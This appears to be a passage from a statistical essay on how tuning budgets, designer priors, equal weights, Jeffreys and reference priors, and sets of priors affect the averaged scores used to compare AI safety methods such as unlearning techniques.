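The five settings of method A have equal weights and score 2, 3, 4, 6 and 40, so F rises by 0.2 at each score. With two tries, the chance that 40 is the best score is 1² − 0.8² = 0.36, and the chance that 2 is the best is 0.2² = 0.04. The first five columns after the number of tries give the chance that each score is the best.

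| Tries | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 40 | Method A, expected best | Method B, expected best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| 2 | 4% | 12% | 20% | 28% | 36% | 17.3 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.6% | 15.2% | 29.6% | 48.8% | 22.1 | 16.8 |

Method B is better for an operator who makes one try, and method A is better for an operator who makes two or more. These draws can repeat a setting. An operator who makes two tries without repeating a setting should expect 18.9 with A and 16.6 with B. A also overtakes B at two tries under the designer's prior from the original example, which puts 30 per cent of the weight on setting 3. Under that prior, B leads by 16.2 to 15.0 with one try, and A leads by 22.9 to 16.9 with two.

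Tuning thus reweights the prior. The scores in the table stay the same, and weight moves from the low ones to the high ones. If the configurations form a continuum, n tries multiply the prior density at configuration c by n F(f(c))ⁿ⁻¹. With two tries, the density nearly doubles for the best configurations, stays the same at the median and falls almost to zero for the worst.

An evaluator who moved weight towards high scores and presented the result as a plain average would exaggerate the method's performance. Here the operator does the selecting, so a forecast that ignored the selection would be too low. The calculation is valid as long as n is the number of tries that operators actually make. As n grows, the two averages approach the tuned results.

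The choice of n matters in real comparisons too. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random configurations of each of two classifiers that sort sentences from film reviews into five grades. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had the higher expected best score for up to about 10 tries, and a neural network did better beyond that. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compared full searches of 200 trials per algorithm and dataset with shorter ones. In continuous control, where a system's actions vary smoothly, most of the improvement in the best score came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. A developer who stops when the score stops improving may therefore stop too early to know which algorithm is better.

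Estimates for large n are also unreliable when they come from few runs. In one comparison in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025), standard confidence bands computed from 48 search results became uninformative beyond eight tries. The paper extends the bands past 48 tries by modeling how scores behave near the optimum, which requires an extra assumption.

Evaluators of unlearning methods often fix the budget so that no method benefits from a longer search. *Unlearning Under Imbalance* (2026) gave every method the same computing time and kept its best run. One test in *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) gave each method nine runs, usually three learning rates combined with three values of one other hyperparameter. Gradient ascent has no other hyperparameter, so it got nine learning rates and, despite the equal budget, three times as many chances to find a good one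 as most other methods.

Even once the prior is agreed, the evaluator must decide how many tries to assume, and operators will differ in how many they make. With equal weights over settings, method B is still ahead on average if more than a sixth of operators make one try and the rest make two. Teja S and colleagues suggest also averaging over the number of tries, with more weight on small numbers. Those weights are a second prior, which the evaluator must defend too.

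### Fitting the prior on one set of tasks and testing on another

Teja S and colleagues fitted their priors on the DeepOBS tasks, and eight of the nine tasks in their comparison also came from DeepOBS, so they used the data twice. A prior fitted to settings that did well on a task will give good results on that task, but users with a new problem may do worse.

Applying their 20 per cent rule to methods A and B gives averages that are nearly the tuned results, even though the evaluator has formally averaged over a prior. For method A, only setting 3 comes within 20 per cent of the best score, so a prior fitted to the surviving settings puts all its weight there, and the average is 40. For method B, settings 2, 3 and 4 survive, and weighting them equally gives an average of 16.7.

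The real case is milder because Teja S and colleagues pooled settings from several tasks and fitted only simple curves, so no single task could shape a prior very much. They also treated every optimiser the same way, but they did not measure the remaining bias. They left the fitting out of the tuning budgets, arguing that anyone can reuse the priors on new tasks. That argument needs to be tested on tasks not used in the fitting.

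In *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets*, van Rijn and Hutter (2018) had already run such a test for older kinds of classifier. They held out each of 100 datasets in turn, took the ten best configurations on each of the other 99, and fitted a smooth curve to the values of each hyperparameter. They then used these curves as the prior for a search on the held-out dataset, and ran the same search with uniform draws for comparison.

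Van Rijn and Hutter found that the learned priors gave significantly better results for all four classifiers they tested. Counting a tie as half a win, their reported ranks imply that the learned prior won on 71 to 73 per cent of datasets for three of the classifiers and on 60 per cent for the fourth, a support vector machine with a radial kernel. Past experience therefore helped more often than not, but on a substantial minority of datasets, ignoring it would have worked at least as well. They had expected some such cases because datasets differ.

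*Beyond Foundation Models* (Chistyakov, Sergazinov and Babenko, 2026) takes the idea much further. They tried 4,000 configurations of several prediction models on 4,000 artificial datasets, and for each model picked a short list that most often beat a random list of the same length. A user with a new dataset tries only the configurations on the list. The list is a designer's prior that gives equal weight to each configuration on it and none to any other.

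They also learned lists from real datasets. This required an audit, which removed 18 of the 200 datasets for overlapping with the test benchmark or sharing a source with it. Artificial datasets cannot overlap with it in this way. The real datasets gave better lists when the computing budget was small, but as the budget grew, the remaining 182 stopped yielding improvements and the artificial ones overtook them.

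On a benchmark of 142 real datasets, the lists from artificial data beat random settings overall for all four models tested. For three of them, the lists did worse on some subsets of the benchmark, most often where the test data came from a later period than the training data or from groups absent from it. Operators of a safety method are usually in that position because they choose a setting now for users who will arrive later.

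A designer of a safety method could run a similar check with language models in place of datasets. The designer would tune the method on several models, fix the weights on the configurations, and have an evaluator score the method on a model that nobody used for tuning. If the average held up, the designer's knowledge would be useful to an adopter. Publishing the weights before the test would also address the suspicion that the designer chose them to make the method look good.

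### What the designer may get wrong

Teja S and colleagues, like van Rijn and colleagues, fit a separate distribution to each hyperparameter, which ignores which values work well together. Suppose a method has two controls, each set low or high. It removes 30 points of harm when one is low and the other high, but none when they match. Half the successful configurations have the first control low and half have it high, and the same is true of the second. A prior fitted to each control separately therefore makes all four combinations equally likely. The method's average under that prior is 15 points, whereas a designer who listed only the two good combinations would get 30.

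Such interactions occur in practice. For support vector machines with a sigmoid kernel, van Rijn and Hutter found that the interaction between two hyperparameters, gamma and complexity, explained more of the variation in performance than complexity alone. Teja S and colleagues tried to account for an interaction between SGD's learning rate γ and its momentum μ, which controls how much of each update carries over to the next. They calibrated priors on γ and γ/(1 − μ), then derived μ from the two. This helped with small budgets but did worse than independent draws with large ones, apparently because independent draws explored more new combinations. Their conclusion about Adam did not change.

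Overconfidence is more worrying. Suppose the designer of method A puts 80 per cent of the weight on setting 3 and 5 per cent on each of the others, which gives an average of 32.75 points. On another operator's model, the scores of settings 3 and 4 may be swapped, making setting 4 the best. The same prior then gives an average of 7.25 points, less than the 11.0 from equal weights. Tuning hardly helps, because three draws from this prior have only a 14 per cent chance of including setting 4, compared with 49 per cent under equal weights.

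Good settings for unlearning do seem to change between models and datasets. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) states that settings tuned on one model or dataset frequently fail on others. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) used settings from one unlearning benchmark, TOFU, as the starting point on another, RWKU. But it cites evidence that some methods need much smaller learning rates on RWKU, so the old values would have been too high for those methods, and it describes a plan for a separate search over learning rates. Even after Chew and colleagues had searched for settings separately for each method, KL Min ranked third of nine on one model and seventh on another. A careful designer who had worked only with the first model would have been too optimistic about KL Min on the second.

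*PriorBand* (Mallik, Hvarfner and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens to a search when the expert is wrong. The expert's prior gives the probability that each configuration is the best one, which is different from the probability that it is sensible and usually narrower. On artificial test functions, drawing every configuration from the prior worked best when the prior was good, and ignoring the prior worked best when it was misleading. Drawing half from the prior and half uniformly was fairly safe in both cases but never the best.

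The search method PriorBand mixes draws from the prior with uniform draws and small changes to the best configuration found so far. It relies less on the prior when the best results lie elsewhere. Across 12 benchmarks, with a budget of about 12 full training runs, a good prior made PriorBand faster than a standard search that used no prior. With a terrible prior, built around the worst of 50,000 random configurations, it caught up with the standard search.

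Mallik and colleagues made their bad priors on purpose, so their results don't show how often real designers are wrong or by how much. But the results suggest a simple safeguard against a wrong prior. If the evaluator moves half of the overconfident designer's weight to a uniform prior, method A's average falls from 32.75 to 21.9 points when the designer is right and rises from 7.25 to 9.1 when the peak has moved. The evaluator still has to decide how much to trust the designer, and can base that on how well the designer's earlier recommendations worked on new models.

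### When operators cannot measure the harm

Everything about the best of n tries assumes that operators can recognise the best try. In practice, they choose the setting with the best validation score, from their own trial runs, and hope that it also performs best in use. Bajgar and colleagues show how much of the benefit survives. If the two scores follow a bell-shaped joint distribution, the expected result after n tries is

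μ + ρ σ k_n

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the score in use, ρ is the correlation between the validation score and the score in use, and k_n depends only on the number of tries. It is about 1.16 for five tries and 1.54 for ten. Suppose σ is 5 points. Ten tries then add 7.7 points if the validation score is a perfect guide and 2.3 points if ρ is 0.3. If ρ is zero, they add nothing. In some of their own experiments, Bajgar and colleagues found correlations close to zero.

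Without a signal, an operator who tries three strengths of method A and keeps one is choosing at random. Method A's expected reduction falls from 22.1 points back to 11.0, and method B's goes back to 15.6, so B is ahead again however many tries the operator makes. An imperfect signal may not reverse this. With two tries, A would catch up only if operators picked the better setting about 92 per cent of the time, assuming they were equally reliable with every pair. They would probably exceed that rate when one of the pair is setting 3, because a gap of 34 points or more is easy to see.

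When a harm is rare, tests reveal very little about which setting of a safety method prevents it best. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 conversations, and a safety method halves this rate at one setting and does nothing at the others. An operator who tests each setting on 1,000 conversations will see no failures about 90 per cent of the time at a useless setting and 95 per cent of the time at the good one. Even with 240,000 conversations at each setting, the operator would expect 24 failures at a useless setting and 12 at the good one, a difference of only about two standard errors.

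Operators can tune on something easier to measure, but this changes what they select for. One goal of unlearning is to keep outsiders from telling that the model ever trained on the deleted data. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) tests this with privacy scores that compare the unlearned model with one that never saw the data. A real operator has no such model, so the researchers left these scores out of tuning and instead tuned on a combined score for how much the unlearned model still remembers and how useful it remains. When they also ranked the methods without the privacy scores, a simple method called GradDiff came first, because it is prone to removing too much.

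The choice of test examples can mislead operators in a similar way. Chew and colleagues found that unlearning often looks more successful on the examples used for it than on new ones. A model may fail to recognise Tokyo Tower in the photographs used for unlearning but still recognise it from another angle. An operator who tuned on those photographs would favour settings that stop the model from recognising the tower in them but leave the underlying knowledge in place.

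When operators can't tell which setting works better, the case for crediting a method with the results of tuning is weaker, but the designer's advice matters more. These operators will probably keep the default, so the right forecast for them is the plain average A₁(π), with most of the weight on that default. A developer with enough traffic to run 240,000 conversations at each setting can choose a setting much better than they can. If a harm is too rare to detect with that many conversations, even the developer would be guessing.

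## The case for equal weights and formal reference priors

An outside evaluator may have no usage logs and no reason to trust the designer's advice, but can still list the configurations and weight them equally. Anyone with the scores can check the result. Two papers that use the same list produce comparable averages, even if the researchers disagree about which settings are sensible. Every method also gets the same weights, so a designer can't raise a method's average by moving weight to the settings where it works. Method A's 40 points at setting 3 contribute 8 points to its uniform average, even if the designer thinks setting 3 was the obvious choice.

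Statisticians who use more elaborate rules defend them on similar grounds. In *Reference Analysis*, Bernardo offers the priors his rule produces as consensus standards for scientific communication, and says they do not describe anyone's beliefs.

Equal weights also protect someone who doesn't know which settings are good. In the example of the overconfident designer, method A's uniform average stayed at 11.0 points when the best setting moved. With any unequal weights, some arrangement of the same scores across the settings gives less than the plain mean, unless all the scores are equal. This protection is less useful to someone who knows something about the settings, for example that the extremes rarely work.

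### The principle of indifference

The philosophical basis for equal weights is the *principle of indifference*. Under this principle, as Keynes (1921) states it in *A Treatise on Probability*, alternatives are equally probable if there is no known reason to expect one rather than another. By analogy, an evaluator with no reason to favour any configuration should weight them all equally.

Keynes pointed out that the principle relies on an earlier judgement about what is relevant. Treating every ball in an urn of black and white balls as equally likely to be drawn assumes that colour has no effect on the draw. That assumption fails if the black balls are iron, the white ones are tin and the person drawing uses a magnet. An evaluator who gives equal weight to strengths of 0.01 and 10 has likewise judged that nothing known about those strengths is relevant to their weights, even if the higher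 one might leave the model unable to write a sentence.

The classic difficulty is that equal weights on one scale are unequal on another. Keynes takes an example from von Kries about specific volume, the space that a given mass of a substance takes up. Suppose it lies somewhere between 1 and 3. By the principle, it is as likely to be below 2 as above. Density is 1 divided by specific volume, so it lies between 1/3 and 1, and by the same principle it is as likely to be above 2/3 as below. But a density above 2/3 means a specific volume below 1.5, so the specific volume is as likely to be below 1.5 as above, which contradicts the first answer.

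The strength of a safety method raises the same problem. Suppose that a method removes 30 points of harmful compliance at any strength from 0.01 to 0.1, and none at higher strengths. If the evaluator puts a uniform prior on strengths from 0.01 to 1, the working range gets a weight of 0.09/0.99, or 9 per cent. A *log-uniform* prior gives equal weight to each factor of ten. The full range covers two factors of ten and the method works over one of them, so the working range gets 50 per cent. The upper limit matters too:

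| Strengths included | Weight on working range, uniform | Average | Weight on working range, log-uniform | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 1 | 9% | 2.7 points | 50% | 15 points |
| 0.01 to 10 | 0.9% | 0.27 points | 33% | 10 points |

A rival that removes 5 points at every strength would win under both uniform priors and lose under both log-uniform ones.

A prior that is uniform on some scale g(c) has a density proportional to |g′(c)| on the original scale. When g is the logarithm, the density is proportional to 1/c, so low strengths get much more weight than under a prior uniform in c.

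An evaluator who uses a finite list still has to choose a scale. Two evaluators can truthfully report that they gave every configuration the same weight, yet get different results. If one lists strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, the method works at two of the four settings. If the other lists the whole numbers from 1 to 10, it works at none.

A prior that looks vague about settings can therefore strongly favour particular results. *A Note on the Evidence and Bayesian Occam's Razor* (Murray and Ghahramani, 2005) gives an example with classifiers, where a very wide prior on the parameters makes sharp boundaries between the two classes typical. Similarly, a uniform prior over strengths from 0.01 to 10 puts 90 per cent of its weight on strengths above 1. If the method is useless at those strengths, this prior nearly guarantees a poor average before the evaluator runs any tests.

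Keynes tried to save the principle of indifference by restricting it to alternatives that nobody can divide into smaller ones of the same kind. An interval of strengths always contains smaller intervals, so it fails this test. He still allowed the principle for a line cut into short pieces of a fixed length. Ramsey (1922), in *Mr Keynes on Probability*, replied that one can cut up both the range of densities and the range of specific volumes this way, which brings the contradiction back.

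With a finite set of combinations, Keynes's restriction gives a single answer, though evaluators may not like it. Suppose a method has ten optional filters, each either on or off. Each of the 1,024 combinations gets a weight of 1/1,024. About two-thirds of the weight falls on combinations with four, five or six filters on, and only 0.1 per cent on the one with all ten. An evaluator who gave equal weight to each possible *number* of active filters would put 9 per cent on all ten. Keynes discusses the same choice for an urn with an unknown proportion of black balls, and he argues for equal weight on every full combination. If most operators switch every filter on, an average weighted that way barely reflects the configuration they use.

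### Bertrand's chords and Jaynes's reply

Joseph Bertrand posed the best-known puzzle about indifference in 1889. Someone draws a chord, a straight line between two points on a circle, at random. What is the probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle? *The Well-Posed Problem* (Jaynes, 1973) lists three answers: 1/2 if the chord's distance from the centre is uniform, 1/3 if its endpoints are uniform around the edge, and 1/4 if its midpoint is uniform over the circle's area.

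Jaynes argued that the question has a definite answer, though most writers had concluded that it doesn't. He imagined someone tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor. The question doesn't specify the circle's size or position, so a definite answer can't depend on either. Uniform points around the edge fail this requirement, because straws that crossed one circle's edge at uniform points would not do so for a smaller circle inside it. Uniform midpoints fail when the circle is shifted slightly to one side. Only the first answer, 1/2, meets the requirement. Jaynes and a colleague then tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely matched his prediction.

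He concluded that people should apply the principle of indifference to whole problems. Two people who face the same problem in different units or from different positions should give the same answer, regardless of which events seem equally likely to them.

When a hyperparameter's units are arbitrary, there is a good argument for giving it a log-uniform prior. Suppose a safety method adds a multiple c of some vector to a model's internal activations. One team scales the vector to length 1 and another scales it to length 10, so a strength of 1 for the first team is a strength of 0.1 for the second. If the choice of length is arbitrary, the rule for setting weights should not depend on it. The range from 0.01 to 0.1 should then get the same weight as the range from 0.1 to 1, and the same reasoning applies to any other change of units. Only a log-uniform prior, which gives equal weight to each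 factor of ten, meets this requirement. The argument doesn't apply to the fraction of training examples that a method uses, because 0 and 1 have fixed meanings there.

Jaynes's argument doesn't supply the range, though. The log-uniform prior has infinite total weight over all positive strengths, so the evaluator has to cut it off somewhere, and the table shows how much the cut-off can matter.

Symmetry also gives no reason to expect that operators will use each setting equally often. Jaynes's prediction about the straws held because nobody can aim a straw well enough to produce one pattern on one circle and a different pattern on the next. With enough skill, he says, a person could produce any distribution. Operators choose a strength deliberately, as a skilled thrower would choose where a straw lands. Symmetry can therefore justify equal weights as a neutral standard, but a forecast of real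 use still needs usage data.

Even in the original problem, Jaynes may not have settled the matter. R-bloggers' *failures and uses of Jaynes’ principle of transformation groups* (2015) quotes a paper by Alon Drory, who claims that all three answers follow from exactly the same symmetries. Jaynes also admitted that he couldn't solve a related puzzle, which asks how likely a mixture of water and wine is to be at least three-quarters wine, given that it is at least half wine. The answer is 1/2 if the proportion of wine is uniformly distributed, but 1/3 if the ratio of water to wine is. Jaynes suspected that the puzzle is too underspecified for any answer to satisfy every symmetry. The philosopher van Fraassen regards it as settled that neither indifference nor any other logical principle fixes probabilities uniquely.

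An evaluator can accept van Fraassen's view and still use equal weights as a convention. But the convention must also specify the scale and the range, which "we averaged uniformly" leaves out.

### Why a wide range penalises a method

Bayesian model comparison has the same dependence on range. Statisticians score each model by its *marginal likelihood*, or evidence, which is the probability the model assigns to the observed data, averaged over the prior on the model's parameters. This has the same form as averaged performance, with parameter values in place of configurations and the probability of the data as the score.

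MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, shows that the evidence is approximately a product:

evidence ≈ best-fit likelihood × Occam factor

The first term is the probability of the data at the best parameter value. The *Occam factor* is the width of the range of parameter values that remain plausible given the data, divided by the width of the range the prior allowed. The name comes from Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. A model that fits the data only within a very narrow range of parameter values has a small Occam factor.

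A similar product holds for a safety method that works equally well within one region and not at all outside it. If it removes h points over a region of width w, and the uniform prior covers a range of width W, then

A(π) = h × w/W

For the method that works at strengths from 0.01 to 0.1, this is 30 × 0.09/0.99, or 2.7 points. The reason for averaging is to penalise methods that need fine tuning, and the factor w/W does this.

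With several hyperparameters, the factors multiply. A method that needs each of three hyperparameters to lie in a particular half of its range works in one-eighth of the space. If the designer fixes two of them at good values in the code, the method works in half the remaining space and its uniform average rises fourfold. Operators who had always used the recommended values would notice no difference. MacKay would treat the two versions as different models, because he counts a model's prior as part of its definition, much as Teja S and colleagues do for optimisers.

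The penalty is justified for models by a reason that doesn't apply to safety methods. A model that allows many parameter values spreads its predictions over many possible data sets, so it assigns less probability to the data observed. A safety method makes no predictions. If the evaluator raises the upper limit on strength from 1 to 10, an operator who uses 0.05 still gets the 30-point reduction. The penalty is fair only to the extent that somebody might use the added strengths.

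Not all statisticians want to penalize complex models. Gelman wrote in an exchange with MacKay that he almost always wished he were fitting a bigger model than the one he was using (*David MacKay and Occam's Razor*, 2011).

With a wide enough prior, the penalty can outweigh strong evidence. This is *Lindley's paradox*. Suppose that an analyst compares two hypotheses about some quantity. One is that it equals exactly zero. The other is that it has some other value, which the analyst describes with a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. The measurement comes out three standard errors from zero, which a conventional test would treat as strong evidence against zero (p is about 0.003). The Bayesian verdict depends on the width of the prior:

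| Standard deviation of the prior, in standard errors | What the data favour |
|---|---|
| 10 | A non-zero value, by 8.6 to 1 |
| 100 | Zero, by 1.1 to 1 |
| 1,000 | Zero, by 11 to 1 |

The measurement is the same in every row. As the prior widens, it puts more weight on enormous values that fit the data very badly, so the average for the second hypothesis falls. *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2015) explains that when the prior's variance is infinite, the analyst selects zero whatever the data. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, recounts Lindley's original version, which keeps the prior fixed and increases the sample size. This has the same effect because a larger sample shrinks the standard error, making the prior wider relative to it.

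The hypothesis of exactly zero avoids the penalty because it has no parameter to average over. A safety method with no adjustable strength has the same advantage. Suppose a fixed filter removes 1 point of harmful compliance. Under a uniform prior over strengths from 0.01 to 1, an adjustable method removes more, 2.7 points on average. If the evaluator extends the range to 10, that average falls to 0.27 points, less than the filter removes, although the adjustable method can remove 30.

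The range matters less when two methods share the same hyperparameter and neither has any effect outside its own working region. Both averages then have the same W in the denominator, so extending the range shrinks both by the same factor and can't change which is higher. The choice of scale still can. Suppose a second method removes 10 points at strengths from 0.5 to 1. Under any uniform prior that covers both regions, the second method has the higher average, because 10 × 0.5 is more than 30 × 0.09. Under any log-uniform prior that covers both, the first method's average is about ten times the second's, because it removes three times as many points and its region, which spans a factor of ten rather than two, is about 3.3 times as wide on a log scale.

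Equal weights are easiest to defend when the methods have the same hyperparameters on the same scale, and hardest when one method has more to adjust than the other, as is common when evaluators compare a filter with a training method.

### Jeffreys and reference priors

Some statistical rules give the same prior on every scale. The *Jeffreys prior*, for example, has a density proportional to the square root of the *Fisher information*, which measures how sharply the probability of the data changes when the parameter changes slightly. If an analyst switches from a parameter to its logarithm, the density changes by exactly the factor needed to keep the weight on every range the same, so Keynes's contradiction about volume and density can't arise.

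Bernardo (1979), in *Reference Posterior Distributions for Bayesian Inference*, proposed a more general rule, intended to produce conclusions that reflect the data and add as little other information as possible. Bernardo and Ramón (1998), in *An introduction to Bayesian reference analysis*, explain that the missing information is what an infinitely large experiment would reveal about the parameter beyond what the analyst already knows. The *reference prior* is the prior that maximizes this missing information. Because the missing information can be infinite, the formal definition uses a limit of larger and larger experiments. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009) note that, for a single continuous parameter, Bernardo's original argument led to the Jeffreys prior whenever the posterior approaches a bell shape as data accumulate.

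An evaluator tired of arguing about scales might want to use one of these rules for configurations. To see what would happen, suppose that a method either blocks a harmful request or fails to, and write p(c) for the probability that it blocks one at strength c. Let y be 1 if it blocks the request and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithm of the probability of one outcome is

y log p(c) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(c))

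and its derivative with respect to c is

p′(c) [y − p(c)] / [p(c)(1 − p(c))]

The Fisher information is the expected square of this derivative. The expected value of [y − p(c)]² is p(c)(1 − p(c)), so the Fisher information is p′(c)² / [p(c)(1 − p(c))]. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to its square root:

π(c) ∝ |p′(c)| / √(p(c)(1 − p(c)))

Wherever performance is flat, p′(c) is zero and the configuration gets no weight. A method that blocks 90 per cent of requests at every strength from 0.1 to 1 has the robustness evaluators want, but this prior gives that whole range no weight. If the blocking rate is the same at every strength, all the weights are zero and the average is undefined.

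The Jeffreys prior can hide a large difference between two methods. Suppose each blocks 10 per cent of requests at the weakest strength and 90 per cent at the strongest, and neither rate ever falls as strength increases. The first method climbs to 90 per cent within the first hundredth of the range and stays there. The second stays at 10 per cent until the last hundredth. Equal weights give averages of about 90 and 10 per cent. The Jeffreys prior puts all its weight where the rate is changing and gives both methods exactly 50 per cent. For any method whose rate never falls as strength increases, the Jeffreys average depends only on the lowest and highest rates, regardless of how much of the range works well.

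The formula also contains p(c), which is what the evaluator is trying to measure. In an ordinary statistical problem, the analyst knows how the probability of the data depends on the parameter, so they can write down the prior before seeing any data. Here, the evaluator would have to run the method first. Two methods with different performance functions would also get different priors, so the evaluator would lose the common standard that made equal weights attractive.

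None of this is a fault when statisticians use the rule as intended, to estimate an unknown parameter from data, because it makes sense for them to concentrate on values that they can distinguish using the data. But nobody needs to estimate a safety method's strength from how many requests it blocks, because the operator set it.

### Prompts and near-duplicates

Prompts have no natural scale or range, so an evaluator who averages over them usually makes a list and weights every entry equally. The weights then depend on how the list divides up the possibilities. Keynes also gives the example of someone who knows nothing about the sizes of countries, and who might think a person is as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France. This makes the British Isles twice as likely as France, but if the list had only the British Isles and France, the same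 reasoning would make them equally likely.

Suppose a method reduces harmful compliance by 40 points under one system prompt and by 10 points under each of three others. The uniform average is 17.5 points. If someone adds four rewordings of the first prompt and the method also achieves a 40-point reduction under each, the average rises to 28.75, even though the list covers no new kind of prompt.

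The evaluator can fix this example by grouping the rewordings, giving each group a quarter of the weight and dividing it equally within the group, which returns the average to 17.5. But someone has to decide which prompts belong together, and Keynes's test of indivisibility doesn't help with that. An exact string of text passes the test, since any change makes it a different string, but giving equal weight to every possible string of a hundred words would put nearly all the weight on gibberish.

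Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, provide a practical way to average over a long list of prompt templates. Testing a model on every question with a hundred templates takes a hundred times as many queries as testing it with one. Their method, PromptEval, tests only a small sample of the template-question pairs, spread evenly over both. It then fits a statistical model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the quality of the template minus the difficulty of the question. Each template's estimated score combines the model's observed answers with predictions for the questions not tested with that template.

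On MMLU, a test of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, PromptEval could accurately estimate how scores varied across 100 templates with about as many evaluations as running two templates in full. Every template counts equally in the result. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest treating the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert at writing prompts could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what a user with no such skill might get. The extremes were harder to estimate than the median and usually needed more runs, which is a drawback for safety work because the worst prompts often matter most there.

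They used PromptEval to measure ability, but an evaluator could apply it to a safety method by scoring whether the model refuses a harmful request, with the method on and off. Their results also show that the weights don't always matter. When they averaged over all 57 subjects, Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first of the 15 models with every template, so no choice of weights over those templates could displace it. In another test, they had a model judge the answers of four other models with similar abilities, using 100 templates. The ranking of the four changed in 36 per cent of the templates, so different weights could produce a different order.

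Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that PromptEval leaves open which templates to include. They suggest that the choice of any one template matters less when there are many. That is clearly right for a single template, since one in a hundred carries only a hundredth of the weight. But the templates in a list usually come from a common source, such as a language model asked for variations. If that source tends to produce polite, well-punctuated prompts, the whole list will be skewed toward them, and a longer list from the same source won't correct the skew.

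For the judging test, Maia Polo and colleagues had ChatGPT write 10,000 prompt variations and cut them to 100 by deleting those that were too similar to each other. This stops a large group of near-copies from dominating the average, but it assumes that prompts with similar wording produce similar results, which is often false. They cite work by Sclar and colleagues in which subtle format changes moved a model's accuracy by as much as 76 points. Two prompts that look like duplicates may therefore be the pair that best reveals a method's weakness. The evaluator could find such pairs by comparing scores before deleting any prompts, but would then be choosing the list after seeing the results.

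Deleting near-copies makes sense when a language model wrote the prompts, because the number of copies reflects only how the evaluator generated the list. It can be a mistake when the prompts come from usage logs. If 500 people asked for nearly the same thing, reducing their prompts to one discards information about how common the request is in deployment.

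## The case against settling on a single prior

Suppose two evaluators each give the five strength settings equal weight. One has logs of a million harmful requests, split almost evenly across the settings. The other has no idea which settings operators will use and weights them equally by default. Both report an average of 11.0 points for method A and 15.6 for method B, but only the first evaluator has good evidence that B will prevent more harm. For all the second knows, most requests will arrive at setting 3 and A will do far better. Readers who see only the averages can't tell which evaluator to rely on.

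When an evaluator's knowledge doesn't determine the weights, reporting a single average overstates what the evaluator knows. Repeating the tests doesn't fix this, because it reduces uncertainty about the performance f but not about the prior π. An ordinary confidence interval around the average also leaves out uncertainty about π, because it is calculated with the weights fixed.

Someone who needs a safety method still has to pick one, and the choice implies something about the weights. Picking A makes sense only if setting 3 has roughly a third of the weight or more. A defender of single priors can therefore argue that the evaluator may as well state the weights. But people often have to choose without evidence for the weights that would justify their choice, and readers of a safety evaluation need to know when that has happened.

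### Sets of priors

An evaluator who can't defend one prior can compute the method's average performance under every prior that seems admissible and report the lowest and highest averages. The statistician James Berger and others developed this approach, called robust Bayesian analysis. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) explains that the gap between the two averages measures how robust the conclusion is. If the gap is small enough, the analyst doesn't need to know the prior exactly.

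A simple way to build such a set is the *contamination class*, which contains every prior of the form

(1 − ε)π + εq

Here π is the evaluator's best guess at the weights, ε is the share of the weight in doubt, and q is any prior at all. A method's average is lowest when q puts all its weight on the method's worst configuration, so

lowest average = (1 − ε) A(π) + ε × lowest score

and the highest average follows in the same way from the highest score. If the evaluator starts from the designer's prior and doubts a fifth of it (ε = 0.2), the two methods come out as follows:

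| | Designer's prior alone | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 15.0 | 12.4 | 20.0 |
| Method B | 16.2 | 15.8 | 16.6 |
| A minus B | −1.2 | −3.4 | +3.4 |

With a fifth of the weight in doubt, either method could be ahead by 3.4 points.

The last row applies the same prior to both methods, so its range can't be found by subtracting the ends of the rows above it. A's average is lowest when the doubtful weight falls on setting 1, and B's is highest when that weight falls on setting 3, so the two extremes can't occur under the same prior. If operators would use the two methods differently, each method needs its own q, and the range widens to about −4.2 to +4.2.

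Every prior in a set can favor the same method. If the evaluator starts from the deployment distribution and again doubts a fifth of the weight, A leads by 7.2 to 14.0 points across the set. The evaluator can then recommend A without deciding how to assign that fifth.

The contamination class leaves the size of ε to judgement. Where usage logs exist, the *imprecise Dirichlet model*, which comes from the statistician Peter Walley, ties it to the amount of evidence. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, give the formulas. Suppose a log of M requests contains m_k requests of type k. The expected share of type k then lies between

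m_k / (M + s) and (m_k + s) / (M + s)

The evaluator chooses only s, which acts like a number of extra requests of unknown type. Counting none of them as type k gives the lower limit, and counting all of them as type k gives the upper limit. For expected shares, this is the same as a contamination class with the observed frequencies as π and ε = s/(M + s).

An example log has 20 harmful requests, with 14 at setting 3, two each at settings 2 and 4, and one each at settings 1 and 5. With s = 2, the expected share of setting 3 is between 64 and 73 per cent, and A leads B by 9.9 to 13.0 points. With no log, the share could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, and the result ranges from a 12-point lead for B to a 22-point lead for A. With a million requests, the range almost vanishes. The two evaluators who both used equal weights would now give visibly different reports.

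The range from the formulas shows how much the expected share depends on the prior, but it doesn't account for the chance that the 20 requests are unrepresentative. An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval for setting 3's share would be much wider, from about 48 to 85 per cent.

Tunctürk and colleagues applied sets of priors to a system that reads a chemical's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website and lists the official hazard statements, such as a warning that the substance is flammable. Three language models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B) read the page separately, and the system keeps each statement that at least two of them report. The researchers divided the substances into those with one hazard statement and those with two or more. Their method builds on HIP-LLM and, like it, gives a range for the failure rate in each group and then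 weights the groups by usage.

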